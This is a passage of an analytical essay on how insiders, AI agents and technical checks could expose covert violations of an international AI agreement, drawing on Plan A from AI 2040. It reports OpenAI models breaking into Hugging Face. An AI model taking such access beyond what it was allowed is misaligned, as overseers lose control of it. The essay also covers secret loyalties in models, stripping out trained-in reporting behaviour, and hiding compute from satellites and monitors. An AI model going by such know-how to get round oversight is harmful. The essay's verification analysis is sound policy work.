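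The 26% figure does not mean that Anthropic could do the same work with 26% fewer people, since someone still has to choose the tasks, supervise them and check the results. Even a 26% cut would only reduce the 168 people listed for Kimi K2 to about 124. The share of work that still requires people matters more. If people still had to do a tenth of the original work and AI did the rest instantly, the same project would need about 17 people to finish on the original schedule.

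According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company has nevertheless described a future in which people still set the direction, but 100 of them can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower ratio, a project that once took 500 people would take five. These figures describe a scenario and have not been measured, but a violator would benefit from even a smaller gain.

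Anthropic's index measures only how much of the work AI does, not whether outside experts would find the results sound. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI is also trying to automate its research and published an update on that effort in early September.

People are still needed to supervise and review work, which suggests that AI may replace many engineers before it replaces the people who judge their work. A covert project would then lose its largest group of potential informants but keep its senior researchers, who best understand what they are building and may also be the easiest for a Verifier to identify in advance.

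Some violations would not require original research. A government that wants to train a larger version of a known model mainly has to reproduce methods that others have already developed, and AI systems have quickly become better at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can replicate a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Rerunning supplied code is much easier than managing a training run on thousands of chips, but it is closer to what such a government would need to do than inventing a new method is.

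### A few leaders with an AI workforce

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could free leaders from depending on other people. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader could replace them with a workforce loyal to one person. The report is about seizing power, but it applies the same reasoning to secret weapons research, which AI could carry out "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow".

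Scher applies a version of this argument to AI agreements. A covert research project now needs both experts and computing power, but it would need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at AI research. In the extreme case, the only insiders who knew about the project would be the leaders who ordered it and the people who kept the machines running.

An AI workforce would also be easier to watch than a human one, because it never leaves work and its operator can record everything it does and erase its memory. According to Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records each week, of which only about 50 reached a person. A violator could therefore supervise a very large workforce without adding many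 security staff to N.

These systems could expose the project, however. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A similar break-in by a secret project's agents would leave evidence with an outsider whom the violator could not vet or silence. Cutting the agents off from the internet would reduce this risk but might make them less useful.

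The argument also depends on AI that does not exist yet. Forethought described systems that surpass the best human experts in several fields, far beyond what was available in April 2025. Anthropic's figures show rapid progress since then, but they do not show AI doing research fully autonomously.

Physical work is a further obstacle. Baker and colleagues expect that people may still build and maintain data centres, lead organisations and oversee the use of AI even if AI replaces every engineer. Forethought thinks robots could eventually take over manual labour too, but only after significant technical progress. Until then, a hidden data centre will still need builders and suppliers. The need for such workers offers much less protection against secret use of a declared data centre, because the electricians and guards there would be doing their normal jobs.

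Replacing a project's engineers with AI creates potential witnesses, because engineers who leave or move to other work still remember what the project was doing and may wonder why it no longer needs them. They may have nothing to report, though, if the change happens before the violation begins. Automation also weakens a check proposed by Baker and colleagues, which compares the number of staff on the Prover's list with the number normal for such work. A short list proves little if a lawful project might employ either 20 people or 200.

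An agreement could try to keep AI from replacing the insiders it relies on. Scher suggests preventing the development of models that can automate prohibited research, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring models to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Sufficiently capable models may also exist before governments reach an agreement, and companies' security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing one.

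Another response is to place outsiders inside the organisations that remain. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. The draft treaty would let the United States and China station auditors at selected high-risk organisations. As a precedent, Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The violator does not choose these outsiders for loyalty, and replacing its own staff with AI does not reduce their number. But they can work only at organisations that the Verifier knows about.

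### AI systems as informants

If AI systems replace human workers, they could in principle replace human whistleblowers too. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour or never add it, but point out that those people would be potential whistleblowers.

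That reply is correct, but removing the behaviour could take very few people. At a rate of 0.001 disclosures per person per year, five engineers would add only about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a disclosure over three years, and a violator could choose them from its most trusted staff. The requirement would be more valuable if the violator had to remove the behaviour again from each new model, or if removing it made the model noticeably worse at its work.

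Thousands of AI agents also don't count as independent informants, because copies of the same model are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways. If one copy would report a violation, the violator has to worry about all of them. But a change that stops one copy from reporting will probably stop the rest. This is an extreme form of the earlier problem of shared loyalty within a human team.

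An AI system would also need a way to reach the Verifier. In an isolated data centre it may have no outside connection, and the operator can inspect any messages it does send. Like a compartmentalised engineer, an agent given a narrow programming task may not know enough to recognise a violation, but unlike with an engineer, the operator can control almost everything the agent learns about the world.

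Detection is more likely when a violator uses a model that someone else controls. Many AI companies already scan customers' requests for prohibited uses, such as attempts to make weapons, and Scher thinks they could add prohibited AI research to the list without much difficulty. A violator that rented such a model would expose its plans to a company that may have no part in the violation, though it could avoid this by running its own copy.

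Violators may also distrust models that others have built. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are very hard to detect. Forethought is concerned about leaders using such systems to seize power, but a government running a covert project would have the same reason to worry that a foreign model might have secret loyalties. It would then have to vet its AI systems as well as its staff.

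False reports could overwhelm the Verifier. If each of a company's 30,000 agents had a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly reporting a violation, together they would produce about 11 false reports a year. Agents might also invent details or fall for a customer's prank. But their reports would come with records of the instructions they had received, which investigators could compare with the company's logs.

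Forethought proposes related rules, under which AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade security controls, and independent auditors would check the models, their training data and the code. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that nobody can unilaterally remove others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. This argument is strongest when the violator is a company executive. If the violator is the government, its own oversight offers no protection, so the safeguards have to depend on a foreign company or an international body.

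### Tracking the people who could do the work

As long as AI research depends on scarce experts, a Verifier can start with the experts instead of searching for the project. Article IX of the draft treaty requires each country to set up or empower an agency that maintains relationships with researchers in fields close to prohibited work. International officials could interview people who used to do such work or still work in related areas, and monitor where they are employed.

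How practical this is depends on who counts as a relevant expert. The notes to the draft treaty give several possible boundaries:

| Group | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

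The published contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708 names. The estimate of 5,000 starts from that total and allows for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough information. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter. One suggestion in the notes is to watch hardware companies themselves instead of their employees.

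Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would mean about 20 interviews per working day, which an international body could manage. Interviewing the 70,000 people who attend the top conferences would mean 280 a day. The larger group would also produce many more false leads. If 5% of researchers leave the field each year for ordinary reasons and 30 others leave to join a covert project, those 30 would make up about one in nine departures from a group of 5,000, but fewer than one in 100 from a group of 70,000.

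Investigators could narrow the search by looking for clusters of departures. One researcher who stops publishing may have retired or had a child, but it is harder to explain why ten specialists in the same technique left for unnamed employers. A government could avoid that signal by keeping people in their normal jobs while they worked on the project part-time, although it would have to explain their absences and lost productivity. It could also use new graduates whom nobody was tracking, but they would have less experience.

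Scher would supplement tracking with sting operations, in which officials pretend to recruit for a covert project to find out who is willing to join. Police use the same method in drug and terrorism cases. Stings could make researchers suspicious of genuine approaches from a private group. They would work less well against a state project, because researchers can usually confirm that an offer comes from their own government, and foreign officials who ran a sting might look like spies.

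Criminal penalties would also reduce the number of willing recruits. Scher guesses that if governments banned frontier AI research, total effort on it would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A ban would have little direct effect on people a government had secretly exempted, but it might still affect them indirectly, because a researcher who knows the work is illegal elsewhere may refuse to join or may later have doubts.

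Tracking would place a heavy burden on people who had done nothing wrong. Chinese and American researchers might have to answer questions from each other's governments because of work that was legal when they did it. Employment monitoring could discourage people from changing jobs, taking time off or entering neighbouring fields such as medical AI. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A list of a country's leading AI experts, with their employers and movements, would also help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit.

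The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, offers a less coercive model. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work and contact with colleagues abroad, so they had less reason to sell their skills. An AI agreement could likewise pay people whose work it prohibited to do safety research or develop medical applications. Regular contact through such a programme would let the Verifier notice when someone disappeared. But AI researchers have much better-paid alternatives than Soviet physicists had in the 1990s, so comparable incentives could be expensive.

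Tracking researchers also becomes less useful as AI improves. The absence of 20 leading researchers may be noticeable, but if a project needs only two, along with thousands of AI agents, employment records and interviews are unlikely to reveal much. Inspectors would then have to look for the chips that run those agents.

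## What whole verification regimes could detect

A satellite image, a customs record or a surprise inspection can still expose a violator who keeps every insider quiet. Estimates for whole verification regimes are meant to combine these risks. They mix data about real chips with models and personal judgement, and some of the most quoted figures are based on very little data.

### A covert project in *AI 2040*

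Some of the most specific estimates come from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It describes an agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* has six named authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's promise not to criticise the company. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they do not think people can prevent superintelligence but want to slow it down until the world is ready.

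Under Plan A, the two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a capable Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement. If the United States carries out its part well, the authors estimate with 80% confidence that China could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving unambiguous evidence. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before they allow for later detection. In the scenario branch that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents,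 or 0.25% of a world total of roughly 200 million at the start of 2029.

Alexander writes that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 1.5% hidden, slightly more than the top of the supplement's range. He applies the percentage to all chips in one place and to China's chips in another. If there were 200 million H100-equivalents in total, 1.5% of them would be 3 million, but if China owned a tenth of the total, 1.5% of its share would be 300,000.

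A hidden effort of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Alexander. Someone writing for the project gave the reasons in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026): the effort would struggle to stay hidden, monitoring would make it hard to use the best legal AI systems for its research, and it would have about a thirtieth of the computing capacity that leading companies had before the deal. The commenter estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert effort would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

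A covert project fails in this estimate if it is detected or if it stays hidden but progresses too slowly, so the estimate does not imply that the regime would detect 90% of covert projects. For example, a 30% chance of staying hidden and a one-in-three chance of finishing in time would together give a 10% chance of success. The comment put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or seriously degrade by then at about 50%, much higher than the estimate for a successful secret programme.

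Plan A limits computing capacity, so a violator must keep its secret for much longer, which makes a disclosure much more likely even with a small team. At a disclosure rate of 0.001 per person per year, a team of 30 insiders has an 8.6% chance of a disclosure in three years and a 26% chance in ten. With 200 insiders, roughly the number of people listed for DeepSeek-V3, the ten-year chance is 86%.

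Plan A also helps violators by requiring companies to publish their research. A covert project could use everyone else's discoveries and might need fewer researchers of its own. To limit this advantage, the plan restricts progress in algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through more chips, since a covert project can use published ideas but not other companies' chips.

The authors are very confident that no covert project exists by 2040 in their story, partly because of better lie detectors and ways to check AI systems without exposing private data. Today's lie detectors could not support that confidence. Even without the new tools, the authors think someone would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure. They also acknowledge that their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

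Some critics doubt that a covert project would need so many chips. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, one asked about a brain-like design that could reach superintelligence with much less computing power. The reply was that people had long tried to develop such designs without success, so a sudden breakthrough was unlikely.

Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The critic thought it over 70% likely that espionage would then expose a covert project and that other countries would bomb it. An author replied that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might be decisive in a world that had given up advanced computing. Stricter agreements therefore need better detection, because smaller violations can undermine them.

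### How many chips could stay hidden

The supplement's range is for a future agreement with extensive powers to trace chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what investigators can find with existing methods. It uses data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million (5% of the total) unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

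The true limit could be lower, because one violator is unlikely to own every missing chip, or higher, because knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres containing only 15% of the chips, because it looked for the largest and most visible sites. A company that cooperated with its government could move some of its traced chips to a secret building.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that identifies data centres from satellite images found every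 site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

These results apply to data centres that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. They caution that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

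At the same power use per chip, the 500,000 H100-equivalents in *AI 2040* would need about 500 megawatts, though newer chips would use less. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which China builds the site under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply electricity and cooling water without conspicuous new equipment. This might hide the site from satellites, but engineers would have to alter the dam, and its operators might notice the missing power.

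Chip smuggling gives some indication of how many chips can escape existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Buyers may be using the chips openly within China rather than in secret data centres. But the median is larger than the hidden cluster in *AI 2040*, and smugglers moved these chips while the United States was trying to stop them.

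| Estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips traced to an owner | 15.7 million of 20.2 million | Public and company records |
| AI chips in located data centres | 15% of 20.2 million | Permits, company documents and satellite images |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Documented cases for under half, modelling for the rest |
| Chips China could hide at the start of Plan A | 0.1–1.4% of world capacity | Model |
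| Covert project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 | About 10% | Model, with inputs the authors chose |
| Plan A collapses or degrades by then | About 50% | Judgement |
| Espionage exposes a covert project after chip factories close | Over 70% | One critic's judgement |

### Why technical checks can enlarge a team

Insiders and technical checks can make each other more effective. Suppose 30 people could secretly misuse a declared data centre if nothing monitored its chips. Over three years, the chance of a disclosure would be 8.6%. If the Verifier installs monitoring devices, and the violator needs 30 more people to design, install and maintain a system that fakes their readings, the chance of a disclosure rises to 16.5%. If inspectors also have a 30% chance of finding the tampering, the total chance of detection is 42%.

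A check that usually fails can therefore still be worth having, because the violator has to recruit people to defeat it. Those people can reveal details of the project as well as its existence. For example, a factory engineer who describes one altered chip could lead the Verifier to test every chip of the same design. The monitoring devices also make an insider more credible, because inspectors can check a claim by taking a suspect device apart.

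Controls on new chips have a similar effect. Under Plan A, auditors at the factories would make sure that every new chip went to a licensed data centre, so a covert project could not replace its hardware without help from a thief or smuggler. The critic who favoured closing the factories believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed ten years would have to find new accomplices halfway through. It could make its chips last longer by running them less, but that would slow its research.

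A violator can avoid these extra people by choosing another kind of violation. Better monitoring of declared data centres makes hidden ones more attractive, and better detection of hidden ones makes small-scale research more attractive. The protection a regime provides therefore depends on the easiest route to the forbidden capability, not the average across all routes.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals suggests that researchers have concentrated on monitored data centres and paid less attention to finding hidden ones. Six proposals include challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). Five include whistleblower protections, and four include human intelligence or interviews. Only two include monitoring researchers' employment, and only two include financial intelligence.

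*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack (2025), is one of the broader proposals, combining satellites, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and interviews. Harack outlines workable approaches even under pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be. But he expects technical and political barriers for some uses of AI, especially in mobile devices such as weapons. He also argues that near-term research and policy changes could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. Engineers can test power meters now, so this preparation would be easier for hardware than for human sources, whose loyalty nobody can test before the team exists.

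### One security service behind every layer

In a state project, one security service may vet the staff, guard the building, prepare the cover story and supervise the tampering. If the service is very competent, it weakens every verification layer at once.

Suppose four layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If the layers are independent, the regime detects 94% of violations. Now suppose half of all violators have excellent security services, which lower each layer's chance to 20%, and the other half have poor ones, which raise it to 80%. Each layer still detects half of all violations on average, but the regime detects only 79%. The share that escapes rises from 6% to 21%, and nearly all of the escaped violations are by governments with excellent security services.

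Testing each layer separately would not reveal this problem, so the Verifier would need exercises in which a team with the powers of a real government plays the violator and tries to defeat all the layers together. Even these exercises could not reproduce the fear and loyalty that keep real staff quiet.

Central control also creates a risk for the violator. An engineer may know about one falsified sensor, but a senior security officer may know how the project deceives every layer. If that officer defects, the Verifier could learn about every deception in one interview. Dividing the work between several services would reduce this risk, but they might duplicate effort or tell inspectors inconsistent stories, and more people would know the secret.

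The Verifier benefits most from evidence that the Prover's security service cannot reach. South Africa's weapons staff stayed silent, but a Soviet satellite still detected the Kalahari test shafts. For AI, foreign companies hold much of the equivalent evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A Chinese security service could not easily alter these companies' sales records. It would have much more control over the records of Chinese chip companies such as Huawei and SMIC, so this evidence would become less independent as China made more of its own chips.

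### Following up a lead

AI may make human intelligence sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, a CIA article from March 2026, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood governments with disinformation and noise, and that it may weaken the security of electronic communication. A trusted person who can say which documents are genuine would then be worth more. But counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources, so a member of a closely watched team might have fewer safe opportunities to talk.

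Financial and trade records can reveal a project without any help from its core team. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, this would be about 450 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. C4ADS was not trying to count every smuggled chip, but the gap suggests how much investigators working from trade records alone can miss.

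Company ownership can be harder to trace than shipments. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties would not show that it had diverted any chips. An employee who knew the final customer could settle the question much faster than an analyst reading company registers.

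Challenge inspections depend heavily on leads of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate buildings and inspectors visit 100 at random each year. They would have a 3% chance of reaching a particular hidden site within three years. If an insider's tip that the site is near a certain city reduced the list to 50, inspectors could visit them all in six months.

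The inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. With eight chips in each server, a site of 10,000 chips contains 1,250 servers, which staff could not easily remove in a day. It would take them much less time to delete the files showing what the servers had done. The hardware may be sufficient proof at an undeclared data centre, but at a declared one inspectors need the files or some other record of the chips' activity, so even a short delay could make the inspection useless.

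The sting operations that Scher proposed for researchers might work better against middlemen, because a chip smuggler cannot easily confirm who a new customer is. An undercover buyer might learn which suppliers are willing to evade controls. But a government that took its chips directly from a domestic factory would avoid such suppliers.

Scher's proposal that at least five employees regularly sign statements of compliance is cheaper and less provocative. The Verifier should choose the five, because the organisation could pick people who know nothing about the violation. If 30 people in an organisation of 500 know about it, five random signatories have a 27% chance of including at least one of them. If the Verifier draws a new random group every three months, the chance over three years is about 98%.

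An insider who has so far only kept quiet must now decide whether to lie in writing. If 5% refuse to sign each time, the chance of at least one refusal over three years is about 16%, almost twice the chance of a voluntary disclosure from the same team. But honest people may also refuse, because they are unsure what colleagues are doing or fear legal liability. If only 1% of uninformed employees do so, innocent refusals would outnumber guilty ones by about three to one. The Verifier could reduce this problem by asking people to vouch only for their own work, but compartmentalised staff could then sign honestly while unknowingly contributing to a violation.

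### False alarms, spying and surveillance

The harm from a false accusation depends on what follows it, and Plan A's main deterrent is severe. Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China puts its data centres in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. If either side breaks the deal, the other can destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending the messages.

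The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes before governments reach that point. It argues that radar can confirm a nuclear attack, but evidence of a dangerous AI project may depend on experts who disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loosely structured agreement would be significantly better than the present situation.

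An insider's report should therefore lead to an inspection before it leads to punishment. If the Verifier considers wrongly destroying a rival's data centres nine times as harmful as missing a violation, it should destroy them only when it is at least 90% sure of a violation. In the earlier example, a report from a possible team of 30 raised suspicion from 10% to 23%. If satellites then found unexplained cooling equipment at the reported site, and this were ten times as likely with a violation as without one, suspicion would rise to about 75%. That would justify an urgent inspection but not the destruction of the data centres.

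Confirmation takes time, and there may not be much. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A leaves enormous computing capacity in place, which could produce rapid AI progress if a government broke the rules. It warns that detection has to be fast and reliable, and that several days could be too slow. Voluntary disclosures rarely arrive that quickly. If 500 people knew of such a breach and each had a disclosure rate of 0.001 per year, the chance of a report in the first week would be about 1%. A sudden and frightening order might make people much more willing to talk, but automatic monitoring would be a safer way to detect open misuse of declared chips.

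Verification can also serve as cover for espionage. According to press reports in 1999, US intelligence used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Because of this precedent, a government may refuse interviews even if it has no violation to hide. Because Plan A makes research public, inspectors at declared sites would have fewer secrets to steal. They could still learn who the best engineers are, how a site's security works and which employees might be open to recruitment. Limiting interviews to agreed subjects would reduce this risk.

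The surveillance needed for enforcement could extend far beyond researchers. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes an arrangement in which governments would be physically able to read almost everything people type into AI systems. Worldwide, no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve users with a guarantee that nobody stores their data, about one-millionth of the up to 100 billion without that guarantee. The author who replied to it said Plan A could still work with much more private use, and argued that other likely futures would involve even worse surveillance.

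Such monitoring could also weaken verification by insiders. An engineer who asked an AI system whether a project was legal, or how to apply for asylum, might reveal their doubts to the government running the project. The Verifier would see more clearly how the Prover uses its chips but might lose some of the insiders who could explain that use. Private channels for legal advice would therefore protect the verification regime as well as citizens.

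### What an insider's evidence is worth

The value of insider evidence depends on how likely insiders are to disclose a violation and on what the Verifier can do with the evidence. The table uses a disclosure rate of 0.001 per year for people who understand the violation and 0.0001 for builders and suppliers. The group sizes are illustrative.

| Violation | People who could reveal it | Disclosure within 18 months | Disclosure within ten years | What inspectors could check |
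|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run in a hidden data centre | 40 who understand it, 600 builders and suppliers | 14% | 63% | Building, chips, power and cooling |
| False declaration about a known data centre | 20 | 3% | 18% | Declared code, logs and staff accounts |
| Small research effort | 4 | 0.6% | 4% | Documents and a few ordinary machines |

The most valuable information about a large training run in a hidden data centre is the location, which a builder or supplier may reveal before training starts. Inspectors can confirm the location without trusting the informant. Vetting the core team does little to prevent such a disclosure.

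Far fewer people could inform on a false declaration, but the Verifier knows where they work and can question them. If it interviewed all 20 twice within 18 months, and each interview had an independent 1% chance of exposing the lie, the total chance of detection would rise from 3% to about 35%. An insider could also identify which part of the declaration is false. Inspectors could then rerun that part of the declared work and compare the results, which would take much less computation than repeating the whole training run.

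Some false declarations concern matters of degree, such as how dangerous a new training method is. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagines academics warning an American agency of 200 people that an Indian company has published too little about its new method. The agency is busy with other complaints, and by the time it has talked to the Indian regulator, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Here, people report the problem early and honestly, but the regime has no clear rule for deciding whether it is a violation.

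A small research effort leaves the Verifier with the least evidence. There may be only an informant's testimony, and four researchers can give many innocent explanations for a few servers. An informant could help most by describing the forbidden method. Inspectors could then search for it in the large training runs they already monitor, even if they could not prove who had developed it.
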